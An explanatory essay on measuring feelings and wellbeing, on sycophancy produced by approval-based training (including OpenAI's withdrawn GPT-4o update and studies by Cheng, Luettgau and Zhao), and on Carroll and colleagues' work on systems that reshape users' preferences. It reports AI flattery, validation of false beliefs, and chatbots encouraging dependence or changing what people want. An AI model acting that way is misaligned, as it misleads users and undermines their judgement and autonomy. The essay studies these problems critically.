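Brain recordings might detect pain that doesn't show. In most early work, researchers caused pain in healthy volunteers and looked for signs of it in their brains. But these signs may not carry over to people with chronic pain, as *A Deep Brain Stimulation Trial Period for Treating Chronic Pain* points out. *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Refractory Chronic Pain* instead proposes recording patients' brains as their own pain naturally rises and falls, and matching the recordings with the pain scores they give at the time.

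In a study published in 2023, Prasad Shirvalkar and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, used this approach with four people whose chronic nerve pain had resisted treatment. They placed electrodes in two frontal regions of the brain, the anterior cingulate cortex and the orbitofrontal cortex. For months, the patients rated their pain several times a day and recorded their brain activity each time. The researchers then trained models to predict each patient's ratings from that patient's recordings, and the models could distinguish high pain from low pain. Signals from the orbitofrontal cortex were the most useful, and they tended to differ from the activity that accompanied brief pain during a test.

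The researchers had to find the useful signals separately for each patient. An earlier account of the work, in the *Proceedings of the Eighth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, calls these signals personalised biomarkers and describes the aim as a device that stimulates the brain only when the patient needs it. Existing devices stimulate continuously, and their effect on pain often fades.

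Such a device only has to detect when Peter's pain is worse than usual for him. The recordings can't show whether Peter's 6 means worse pain than Joan's 6, because each model learns the scale of the patient whose ratings trained it. The method also couldn't be used on a newborn, who can't supply the months of ratings it needs. Four patients are too few to show how often it would work.

### Accurate predictions of the wrong thing

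Nearly all these systems learn from what people say about their feelings, so they also learn the errors in what people say. We can think of a report as having three parts:

report = feeling + shared error + random error

When a model learns from many reports, random errors tend to cancel out, but a shared error, such as patients overlooking how long a procedure lasted, stays in the predictions.

Random errors in people's reports make a model look less accurate than it is. If these errors account for a quarter of the variation in the reports, even a model that predicted everyone's feelings exactly could explain at most three quarters of it. Some people who rated their lives 2 in the World Values Survey may have been having a terrible day, and a prediction of 4 could be closer to how they usually feel. We can't tell from the error figures alone how often this happens.

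A further problem arises when a system acts on its predictions. Suppose a careers service recommends whatever a language model predicts will most increase a client's life satisfaction. If the model overrates education, as three of the four models did in the 2025 study, the service will recommend university to people who would have been better off taking a job. The same model might still predict the satisfaction of existing graduates fairly well, because graduates also tend to have higher incomes and better health.

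Tests on survey data don't measure how well a model predicts the effects of an action. Powdthavee cites one study in which models that produced more realistic survey data were hardly any better at estimating what an intervention would do. In another study he cites, language models could often rank the effects of different experimental treatments correctly, but they misjudged how large the effects were. A model might therefore help a careers service choose between two kinds of training, but the service would need to follow up its clients to find out whether either was worth the cost.

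Even a system that correctly predicts the effects of its actions might score highly in a way that nobody wanted. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) still rejected the argument about smiling pictures but admitted a different mistake. By 2008 he had proposed that machines value people's long-term life satisfaction, and he now thought such a machine would change people to make them easier to satisfy. For example, Peter's assistant could gradually persuade him to stop caring about his work. He would then be content with the strong dose, and would truthfully say so when the assistant asked.

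## Does giving users what they approve of make their lives better?

Hibbard came to worry about a machine that would make people easier to satisfy. Developers of today's chatbots mostly train them on whether people like a reply, which is a simpler measure than life satisfaction. That would serve Joan and Peter well if people reliably liked the replies that did them good. Researchers have begun to test whether they do by looking at what kinds of reply people approve of, asking people how they are some weeks after taking a chatbot's advice, and paying people to stop using AI assistants.

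### How approval becomes a training signal

Users show approval when they press a thumbs-up button, pick one of two replies shown side by side, or keep coming back. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how such approval can enter training as one of several reward signals that score each response, alongside signals that measure whether the response is correct or safe.

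Suppose Peter writes that his tablets make it hard to think and that he will stop taking them tonight. One reply praises him for taking charge of his health. Another warns him that stopping suddenly could make him ill and suggests that he ring his doctor first. Peter likes the praise and gives it a thumbs-up within seconds, before he can know whether stopping was a mistake. If he falls ill a few days later, his rating will still count in favour of the praise.

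Agreement also wins approval because users are often right. Suppose seven out of ten users have a sound plan. Suppose also that 80 per cent of users approve when a chatbot agrees with them, whether or not their plan is sound, and 50 per cent approve when it corrects them. A chatbot that always agrees gets 80 per cent approval. One that agrees with the sound plans and corrects the bad ones gets 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × 50 = 71 per cent. Training on approval alone would favour the chatbot that endorses every bad plan. Users would rate it lower only if they could see at the time that their plans were bad, and then they would hardly need the advice.

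This unjustified agreement or praise is called sycophancy. A model can be sycophantic even when it contradicts the user. For example, if Peter writes that he thinks he treated his brother badly, the model can flatter him by saying he did what was right for himself.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem and changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

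The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose training scores each reply by a weighted sum:

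score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user feedback

A candid reply gets 8 from the main signal and 5 from user feedback, while a flattering reply gets 6 and 9. If user feedback has a weight, w, of 0.2 and the main signal has the remaining 0.8, the candid reply scores 7.4 overall and the flattering one 6.6, so training favours candour. If w is 0.4, the scores are 6.8 and 7.2, and training favours flattery. The order changes when w passes one third, even though each reply's ratings on the two signals stay the same.

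OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. The automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no test before release specifically measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update based on the users' positive response, which it now considers the wrong decision. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had probably helped to cause it.

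All of this is OpenAI's own account, and outsiders can't check how much each change contributed. The company has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. That weighting should help when users come to regret a flattering answer. But if Peter never finds out that a reply misled him, he may stay satisfied with it for years.

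### Advice that takes the user's side

The problem extends beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law.

A 2025 preprint by Cheng, Lee and colleagues with the same title describes the tests in more detail. One used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was in the wrong. Readers had blamed the writer in all of the chosen posts, but on average the models said that the writer was not at fault in 51 per cent of them. For general requests for advice, the researchers compared the models' answers with those of popular Reddit replies and professional columnists, which may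 be blunter than a friend's. The comparison therefore shows that the models are more affirming than public advice, but they may not be more affirming than the people users would otherwise have asked.

The preprint also reports two experiments on how such replies affect people. In the first, 804 participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where forum readers had blamed the person in their position. The researchers randomly assigned them to read either a reply that endorsed what they had done or one that agreed with the forum. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants who read the endorsement rated themselves about 2 points more in the right and about 1.5 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

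In the second experiment, 800 participants recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The effects were smaller but in the same direction. People whose chatbot was sycophantic rated themselves about 1 point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to make amends. The *Science* version reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total and again finds that a single conversation can reduce people's willingness to take responsibility.

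Because Cheng and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, the difference between the groups is good evidence that sycophancy changed people's judgements, but weaker evidence that it harmed their relationships. Straight after the conversation, the researchers measured what people intended to do, but they didn't check whether anyone later apologised. They also deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts in the second experiment, so some participants may have owed no apology. Even so, a chatbot that sides with everyone doesn't help people work out whether they were right.

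Participants rated the sycophantic replies about 9 per cent higher in quality in both experiments. They also trusted the sycophantic chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who used these ratings to choose between the two versions would pick the one that left people less willing to make up.

Sycophantic replies mentioned the other person in the conflict less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view. Users can easily overlook this. If Joan quarrels with her sister, only Joan rates the chatbot's advice, and she may think a reply that leaves out her sister's side is a very good summary.

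### Approval in real conversations

People might rate chatbots differently in an experiment than in private. In early 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of Toronto published an analysis of about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. They used an automated tool to look for conversations that could weaken users' own judgement, an effect they called disempowerment. For example, a chatbot might confirm a man's false belief that his neighbours are spying on him, or write a message to his wife that he sends without thinking it through.

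Futurism's *New Study Examines How Often AI Psychosis Actually Happens* reports that researchers found what they called reality distortion in about one conversation in 1,300 and action distortion in about one in 6,000, or roughly 1,150 and 250 conversations in a sample of 1.5 million. The researchers measured the potential for distortion, not confirmed harm, though Futurism describes these conversations as having led to distortion. Because these cases are so rare, even a low rate of false alarms could inflate the counts. If the tool wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 2,000, that would account for about 750 of the 1,150.

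Users who rated conversations with the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons rated potentially disempowering ones more favourably than others. Rating is optional, so these users may not represent those who didn't leave a rating. But a developer who trained on the ratings would have data only from the users who left them, and would be rewarding some of the conversations most likely to mislead those users.

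The researchers also found that ratings fell below average when a conversation contained signs that the user had already acted on Claude's judgement instead of their own. This suggests that some people find out that the advice was bad, and that asking them later could give developers better information. However, people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations favourably, so asking later helps only if the user has noticed the mistake by then.

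### What happened to people who took the advice

None of this shows whether ordinary advice from a chatbot makes people's lives better. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI. In the trial, 2,302 people from a representative British sample each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. About 95 per cent of them answered further questions two to three weeks later.

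The trial had nine groups. In eight of them, people talked to a chatbot about a problem with their health, career or relationships. Each of these groups used a different version of the chatbot. The versions differed in whether the instructions stressed safety, whether the advice was specific or general, and whether the chatbot had personal information about the user. The ninth group, the control, talked to a chatbot about hobbies and interests.

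At the follow-up, 75.6 per cent of people in the eight advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5 per cent in the hobby group (chatbots give advice about hobbies too). People didn't seem more cautious when more was at stake. Even among those who described their problem as very severe, 62 per cent said they had followed the advice.

The effect on wellbeing was much less impressive. The researchers combined ten questionnaires about mood, health and satisfaction into a single score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored 0.09 lower than those who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up, the difference had shrunk to 0.02 (95 per cent interval for the difference: −0.07 to 0.04), so any lasting average benefit over a chat about hobbies was probably very small. About 6 to 8 per cent of people in each group crossed the threshold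 for likely depression or anxiety, so there was no sign that discussing a problem had seriously harmed a few people without affecting the average.

When the chatbot had personal information about people, 77.7 per cent followed its advice, compared with 73.6 per cent when it didn't, and wellbeing at the follow-up was 0.05 higher. But people who received personalised advice still did no better than the hobby group. Luettgau and colleagues think the information probably offset some of the harm from dwelling on a problem, rather than making people better off than they would otherwise have been.

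People who followed the advice improved more than people who ignored it, by 0.11 at the follow-up, but this doesn't show that the advice worked. In the hobby group, the same difference was 0.17. The researchers assigned people to a chatbot at random, but people chose whether to follow its advice. Someone who is ready to make changes may be more likely both to take advice of any kind and to feel better three weeks later.

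The comparison with hobbies is a good way to separate the effect of advice from the effect of a pleasant conversation. It can't show whether talking to a chatbot is better than not talking to one, because every group talked to one. Twenty minutes is also a short conversation, and three weeks may be too soon to tell whether someone was right to change careers. The trial provides little evidence about people in crisis, since it recruited from the general population and filtered out harmful advice. Without the filter, 22 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message.

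The trial shows that people can act on advice without any lasting gain in wellbeing. A developer that counted advice as successful when people acted on it would have recorded a success rate 16 percentage points higher than for the hobby chats.

### Two weeks without an assistant

Another way to find out how AI assistants affect people is to have people stop using them, as Allcott and colleagues did with Facebook. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI service addresses and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages, including any sent from a phone.

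Over the two weeks, the people who stayed away became 0.10 standard deviations less lonely than the one-day group. They also met more people in person and felt better supported. The difference in loneliness is small. If loneliness follows a bell curve and the groups started out equal, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time.

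For 84 per cent of participants, productivity was the most frequent purpose for using ChatGPT, and only about 3 per cent of the topics in their conversations concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some participants said that without an assistant they had asked relatives for recipes or talked over ideas with colleagues. This suggests that people can lose something by using an assistant even when it isn't sycophantic. Suppose Joan asks her assistant how to prune a rose, when she would once have asked her neighbour. The answer may be excellent, and she is right to approve of it, but she misses a ten-minute conversation with her neighbour, which a rating of the answer doesn't measure.

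Zhao and colleagues found an effect on loneliness, but no significant effect on mood or on a broader measure of wellbeing. A hedonist might conclude that little had changed for the participants, while someone who thinks friendship is good in itself would be more interested in the extra time they spent with others.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differed much at the start, but the results are still uncertain for several reasons. Participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or two weeks, and those who expected to become more sociable may have reported that they had. The researchers paid participants and excluded anyone unwilling to give up AI for $40 a week, and the people excluded may be those who benefit most from AI. Among those who finished, 81 per cent of the two-week group complied fully, compared with 92 per cent of the one-day group.

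Dropout also differed between the groups. About 14 per cent of the two-week group and 26 per cent of the one-day group didn't complete the final survey, perhaps because the two-week group could earn a bonus of $80 and the others less than $6. If contented people were more likely to leave the one-day group, that group would look lonelier than it really was. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for dropout and got similar results, but they could only adjust for what they knew about the people who left.

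The researchers had also planned the experiment to detect effects of at least 0.3, three times the size of the one they found. Surveying the same people repeatedly made their estimate more precise than a single survey would, but the evidence was still only moderately strong (p = 0.028). Small effects that only just pass a statistical test tend to be overestimates. The result is more credible because the researchers had named loneliness as one of their outcomes in advance, and because the difference was still there two weeks after people could use AI again, when it was 0.16 among the 442 people who answered.

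### Asking users how their lives are going

Anthropic took the more direct approach of surveying 2,192 Claude users in March 2026 and 624 of them again in September. It asked about satisfaction with life, relationships, self-knowledge and confidence in their own capabilities. Its *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) concludes that how people approached AI was more closely linked to their wellbeing than how much they used Claude.

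According to *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (News, 2026), about 70 per cent of Claude users surveyed said in March that their lives were going well or very well, roughly the same as in surveys of the general public. Time spent with Claude had almost no relationship with wellbeing. People who said they used AI intentionally and felt in control of it reported higher wellbeing on all four measures, while those who felt resigned to using it reported lower wellbeing.

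*有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that the strongest of these correlations was 0.36, between intentional use and self-knowledge. Squared, that means one accounts for about 13 per cent of the variation in the other. Deliberate use may help people to know themselves, but people who know themselves well are probably more deliberate about most things, including AI. People who like to think of themselves as in control may also rate themselves highly on both sets of questions, whatever they do in practice.

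The other result also doesn't show that time spent with Claude has no effect. Suppose that busy, sociable people use Claude more than others, and that using it makes each of them slightly lonelier. The two tendencies could cancel out, and a survey would find no relationship between use and loneliness. The Zhao experiment avoids this problem because the researchers randomly chose which participants gave up AI for two weeks.

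Between March and September, respondents' average confidence in their capabilities fell from 4.21 to 4.12 out of 5, and among people aged 18 to 24 it fell by 0.27. The other three measures didn't change significantly. HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες* reports that the steepest drop was in agreement with a statement about gaining new skills and knowledge. Changes in people's use of Claude did not explain the fall. Many young people start a course or a job in September, and without a comparison group of people who don't use Claude, the survey can't show whether confidence also fell among young people in general.

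Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists other limits of the survey. Anthropic wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales, which researchers have already checked against other evidence, so it is hard to say whether anybody would notice a fall of 0.09 points. The participants were paid volunteers, and heavy users and subscribers were overrepresented. Only 28 per cent of participants answered the second survey, and people who had cut down on Claude were more likely to drop out. If some of them cut down because Claude was doing them no good, the second survey largely missed the people whose experience mattered most.

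Anthropic, which sells the product, also ran the survey, chose the questions and decided what to publish. Nobody outside the company reviewed the work. Anthropic has published unfavorable results, such as the fall among young adults. It also notes that AI companies often publish analyses that address their own questions rather than those of outside researchers, and it has let three outside institutions run studies on data about how people use Claude. But researchers who want to connect people's wellbeing with detailed records of their conversations still usually need either the company's help or participants who will share their own data.

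One survey result suggests that companies can reduce sycophancy when they try. HuffPost Greece reports that between spring and September, the share of conversations in which Claude gave flattering replies fell from 8 to 1 per cent for women and from 2.6 to 0.5 per cent for men. Average life satisfaction hardly changed over the same six months, which is unsurprising because so few conversations had contained flattery to begin with.

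### Why later wellbeing is hard to train on

If immediate approval is a poor guide, developers could instead reward a chatbot for how its users are doing months later. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) argue for a change in this direction in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They point out that the benefits of a chatbot, such as relief, comfort and a finished task, appear at once and show up in ratings. Possible harms, such as fading skills or less patience with other people, build up over many conversations, so a model trained on ratings would learn very little about them.

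The argument is convincing as a criticism of ratings, but later wellbeing has three drawbacks as a reward. It arrives late. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year, so a company that waited six months for results would often be learning about a model it had already replaced. It is also noisy, because Joan's answers about her life vary with her mood and how she uses the scale. Finally, it has many causes, so if Joan is happier in June than in May, the reason may be her assistant, a new mattress, the weather or her sister's visit.

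A randomised trial can deal with noise and other causes by averaging over many people. The number of people it needs in each group is about:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the size of the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect (its power). For an effect of 0.1, about the size of the difference in loneliness, the formula gives roughly 1,570 people per group. An effect of 0.05 would require four times as many, about 6,280. If the trial also measures everyone at the start, and people's first and last scores have a correlation of 0.7, detecting an effect of 0.1 takes only about half as many people, or 800 per group.

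These numbers are manageable for a large company. Luettgau and colleagues cite an estimate that ChatGPT has 800 million users. A developer could give two versions of a chatbot to a few thousand people each, ask how they were doing two months later, and release the version whose users were doing better. More participants would not solve every problem, though. If unhappy users stop answering surveys, even a trial with a million people would give a precise estimate only for those who kept answering.

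Training has to score individual replies, which takes far more data than comparing two versions of a chatbot. Suppose a chatbot gives each user ten replies a day for a fortnight, and these 140 replies together change the user's wellbeing by 0.1 standard deviations. Detecting that total effect takes about 1,570 people per group. If each reply contributes equally, its effect is about 0.0007 standard deviations, and detecting it would take 1,570 × 140², or about 31 million people per group. A developer could instead give all 140 replies the same score, based on how the user was doing at the end. But the reply that helped Joan to sleep would then get the same score as one that told her how to boil an egg, and both would get a low score if her sister fell ill.

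Another shortcut would be to train a model to predict later wellbeing from a conversation and use the prediction as the reward, so that every reply could be scored immediately. But in the UK trial, people who followed the chatbot's advice were doing better three weeks later, so a model trained on those data would probably learn to predict higher wellbeing when the user seems likely to comply. Training on its predictions would then reward persuasive advice, even though the trial gives no reason to think that more persuasive advice would make anyone better off.

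Asking people later whether the advice had helped wouldn't fix this either. Luettgau and colleagues asked, and people who had followed the advice rated its effect about one point higher on a five-point scale than people who hadn't. The difference was the same for advice about hobbies and advice about serious problems.

A developer could get better data by varying the chatbot's habits at random. For example, when users say they are bored in the evening, the chatbot might suggest ringing a friend to half of them and watching a film to the rest. A habit like this can affect the same person many times, so its total effect may be large enough to detect with a few thousand people. The developer could then build the better habit into the reward signal or the chatbot's instructions. Even a wellbeing mode that users chose to switch on would need this kind of evidence. The results would still be averages,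 so they might not hold for a particular user on an evening when she has just quarrelled with her sister.

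## Who decides what is good for a person whose wants can change?

A developer who could measure every user's wellbeing months later would still have to decide what an increase meant. A system can make a person more satisfied by giving her what she wants or, as Hibbard came to fear, by changing her wants to ones that are easier to satisfy. She could rate her satisfaction 9 out of 10 in either case.

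Suppose Joan talks to a companion chatbot for half an hour most evenings. With some encouragement, she would soon talk to it for five hours a day and give up her choir. Today she would rate a month of such heavy use at 2 out of 10 and a month of light use at 6. But a month of heavy use would change her ratings to 9 for heavy use and 4 for light use, because light use would then leave her restless.

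| Who is judging | A month of light use | A month of heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Joan as she is now | 6 | 2 |
| Joan after a month of heavy use | 4 | 9 |

Over two months, the present Joan's ratings give light use a score of 6 + 6 = 12 and heavy use 2 + 2 = 4, so the chatbot should leave her alone. The later Joan's ratings give light use 8 and heavy use 18, so it should encourage her. Averaging the two sets of ratings gives light use 10 and heavy use 11, which narrowly favours encouragement.

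Averaging gives both Joans equal weight, which looks fair, but other weights can change the result. Heavy use wins whenever the later Joan has more than four-ninths (about 44 per cent) of the weight. If we instead weighted each Joan by how long she lasts, a chatbot that changed her early enough would give the later Joan nearly all the weight, and the present Joan's objection would hardly count. Averaging also assumes that both Joans use the numbers in the same way, which is as hard to check as it would be for two different people.

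### When the system's actions change the scores

Reinforcement learning normally assumes that the reward function stays the same while the system learns to earn more reward. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its model, a person has a cognitive state θ (theta), which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can change the person's state.

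One objective they consider scores each moment by the ratings of the person living through it:

total = R_θ1(month 1) + R_θ2(month 2) + R_θ3(month 3) + …

Here θ1 is Joan's state during the first month, θ2 her state during the second, and so on. Light use scores 6 every month. Heavy use scores 2 in the first month and 9 in each later month. Over n months, light use totals 6n and heavy use totals 9n − 7. Light use is ahead by 12 to 11 after two months, but heavy use is ahead by 20 to 18 after three. A chatbot trained to maximise the total over two months would therefore leave Joan a light user, while one trained over three months would turn her into a heavy user.

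Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a simple model with two states, in which the change is permanent. If the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than without it, this objective favours the change over any long enough period. The present Joan's dislike counts only once, so the later Joan's continuing enthusiasm eventually outweighs it.

Training a system to optimize over a shorter period can prevent some of this influence, but it can encourage other kinds. Clickbait gets clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that optimizes only for the next step doesn't account for that loss of trust. YouTube explored optimizing over longer periods partly to avoid clickbait.

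Using only the present Joan's ratings would remove the incentive to please a later Joan, but it could also trap her in her present wants. For example, a therapy chatbot trained on a client's initial wishes might keep encouraging unhealthy patterns of thought that he would otherwise have come to question. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, a man longs to be a poet but would dislike the life once he had it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, even if it made him miserable.

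The table below shows what the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare would recommend for Joan. It assumes that without the chatbot's encouragement she would remain a light user with the same wants.

| Whose ratings count | Result for Joan | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The self living through each month | Heavy use, over three months or more | Rewards changing people |
| The self at the end | Heavy use | Ignores earlier objections |
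| The self at the start | Light use | Can lock in old wants |
| The selves she would have become without the system | Light use | Gives up on helping her develop further |
| The self living through each month, with no influence on her wants allowed | Light use | May permit almost nothing |
| The present self, looking one step ahead | Light use | Misses later costs |
| One self chosen by the designer | Depends on the choice | Someone has to justify the choice |
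| Every possible self, none of whom may do worse than if the system did nothing | Light use | May permit only doing nothing |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful in many settings. Their examples are simple and use invented scores, so they show how each objective can fail but not how often it would. The examples also assume that the designer knows exactly what people would want in every state and how each action would change them. Because the objectives fail even with this knowledge, which a real designer would lack, better data could not remove the difficulty. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves.

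### When does a change count as growth?

Suppose Joan's two columns describe occasional and daily singing instead of light and heavy use of a chatbot. She is shy and rates a month of daily rehearsals at 2, but after trying it she would rate it at 9. Most people would now think her assistant should encourage her, although the numbers are the same. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that the same influence can seem desirable when the story changes but the mathematics doesn't.

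The difference must therefore lie partly in how the change comes about and what it does to the rest of her life. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster discusses the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when it has adjusted to what a person can get, without the person choosing or noticing the change. He distinguishes this from learning and from deliberately training one's own tastes. Someone who prefers the town after living in both town and country may have learned something, but someone who prefers whichever place he is living in has probably just adapted.

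A developer could run a similar test. Half the users would try a month of heavy use followed by a month of light use, and the other half would do the reverse. If both groups ended up preferring light use, that would be good evidence in its favour. But if each group preferred whatever it had done last, neither group's preference could be treated as neutral.

Adaptation matters most when people have very little. In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), Amartya Sen cites a survey taken near Calcutta the year after the Bengal famine of 1943. Nearly half the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, but only about one widow in forty did, although widows were generally more deprived. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water but did not protest until a government programme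 changed how they saw their situation. They then became more discontented and began to demand clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. A system rewarded for their immediate satisfaction would have learned to avoid that programme.

Other changes are hard to judge even for someone who has plenty of good options. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love their new lives, but also that no human can understand what it is like. Becoming a vampire would also change what you care about, so their happiness doesn't show that you should accept. Paul argues that having a first child can be like this. Someone deciding whether to become a parent can't fully know what it will be like for her, and having the child may change what she values.

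A developer with survey answers from a million delighted heavy users would be in much the same position as the person with vampire friends. The answers are good evidence that Joan would be delighted too, but she may reasonably not want to become someone who is delighted by heavy use. Paul suggests that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they would become. Joan should get to answer that question herself, and she can't if an assistant changes her without her knowing.

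A change looks more like growth when the person understands what is happening, can stop it, and gains skills or truer beliefs from it. It looks more like damage when it depends on deception, cuts her off from others, or continues after she has tried to stop. By these signs, the choir would probably be good for Joan and five hours a day with the chatbot would probably be bad. But the signs can conflict. Parenthood is nearly impossible to reverse and takes away a great deal of freedom, yet many parents think it the best thing they ever did. Data can show that Joan has stopped seeing her friends, but not how much this should count against the 9 she sincerely gives her new life.

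### Looking beyond what people want now

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, consider having an assistant follow informed preferences, which leave out a person's mistakes. They regard this as a partial solution, and it works well when people's wants change because they learn. But it doesn't settle Joan's case, because both Joans could know all the relevant facts. The present Joan can know that she would come to love heavy use and still dislike the idea, and the later Joan can remember the choir and not miss it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call such cases genuine value change, in which the new preferences are no more informed or rational than the old ones. They also doubt that adding up a person's successive selves would solve the problem, because someone would have to decide how much each self counts, and the sum would overlook the unity of a person's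 life.

Sen and Nussbaum instead judge people's lives partly by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be. A person who is fasting may eat as little as one who is starving, but only the person fasting could choose to eat. Nussbaum's list of central capabilities includes bodily health, relationships with other people and play. The widows near Calcutta would do badly on such a list even if they complained little. People also remain free not to use their capabilities, which makes the list less intrusive than a list of things everyone must do.

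This freedom causes problems when a system has influenced what someone wants. After a month of heavy chatbot use, Joan still has the capability to go to choir on Thursday but has lost interest. If we object that she ought to be seeing people, we are judging how she uses her freedom, and she can fairly ask who gave us the right. Without that further judgement, a capability list might not reveal any harm from a chatbot that left all her options available but made her stop wanting to go out.

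### Duties that don't depend on the user's latest wish

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose judging assistants by standards suited to their role, rather than by how well they match anyone's preferences. A good assistant would admit uncertainty about what a person values and recognise that some choices have no clearly best answer. It would help the person make an informed decision without pushing one option, and would give their lasting values more weight than a passing request. It would let those values change through reflection, exploration or even drift, but would not manipulate them.

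They argue that developers already train chatbots on standards of this kind. When raters mark an answer as more helpful or less harmful, they usually judge it by the instructions they were given rather than by what they would want in their own lives. Their ratings are evidence about the standard that developers want the chatbot to meet.

For Joan, this would rule out a chatbot that sulked whenever she said goodnight. It is less clear whether it would rule out one that was such good company that she stopped going to choir. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow only "normatively acceptable" change, so people would have to agree on which changes are acceptable. They want everyone affected to negotiate the standards, and don't claim to have a final list. But the negotiators may disagree about what role the chatbot should play, since some users want a butler and others want a frank friend.

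The law already requires people in some roles, such as doctors, lawyers and trustees, to act with loyalty and care for those who rely on them. People with this duty are called fiduciaries. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) explains how a developer could build these duties into an AI system. The developer would first establish what the system is for and whom it must serve, then assess those people's best interests within the system's role.

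Consent alone would not satisfy the duty, because users rarely read the terms they accept and a system can learn to present choices in ways that win their agreement. Obeying users would not always be enough either. For example, an email provider may keep deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted them by mistake. Benthall and Shekman imagine a court finding that a social media company harmed its users with an addictive service. The company argues that users' engagement showed what was in their interest. The court could reply that this assumption is unreasonable given research on addiction and wellbeing, and that the company was negligent to rely on it.

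This would be useful in Joan's case, because a company could not excuse itself by pointing to enthusiasm its own product had created. But her best interests are hard to define. American trust law has a comparatively clear standard, the prudent investor rule, which tells trustees to manage money according to modern portfolio theory. The rule can also let a trustee disregard a client's wish to avoid certain companies for political reasons. There is no equally accepted theory of how Joan should spend her evenings, and a uniform standard could ignore what makes her different from other users.

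Benthall and Shekman also discuss a system that learns what a person values and then plans more patiently than the person would. Suppose Joan counts next month's benefits at half their value. She would choose 6 units of enjoyment tonight over 10 next month, because the 10 count as only 5. An assistant that counted next month's benefits at nine-tenths of their value would value the 10 units at 9 and advise her to wait. People often pay financial advisers for such patience, but someone old or ill may have good reason to want enjoyment now.

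The company's directors may owe duties to shareholders, who profit when Joan keeps talking. Benthall and Shekman answer that a duty to users, if it became law, would bind directors like any other law. But when they wrote, the law was unsettled on whether such duties should cover AI systems in general.

### Choosing to be challenged

If outsiders can't agree on what is good for Joan, perhaps she should choose what kind of help she gets. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that companies should offer at least one widely available assistant mode trained for long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in and choose the assistant's role. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges the user when it matters. The coach would briefly explain any disagreement by citing the user's own goals or the evidence, and the user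 could overrule it or change modes.

The mode would also look for patterns across conversations, such as lost sleep or growing dependence on the assistant for ordinary decisions. Suppose a woman asks every few days whether a man's short replies mean he has lost interest. Telling her not to overthink it may be reasonable once, but after several weeks that answer may be keeping her from facing the situation. A coach could point out how often she has asked and suggest another way to approach it.

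Anderson and colleagues suggest several ways to train such a mode. The one that takes the fewest resources scores individual replies for features that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping the user see another person's point of view. Another method, which takes more resources, compares whole conversations and ranks those that end in less regret or greater clarity higher.

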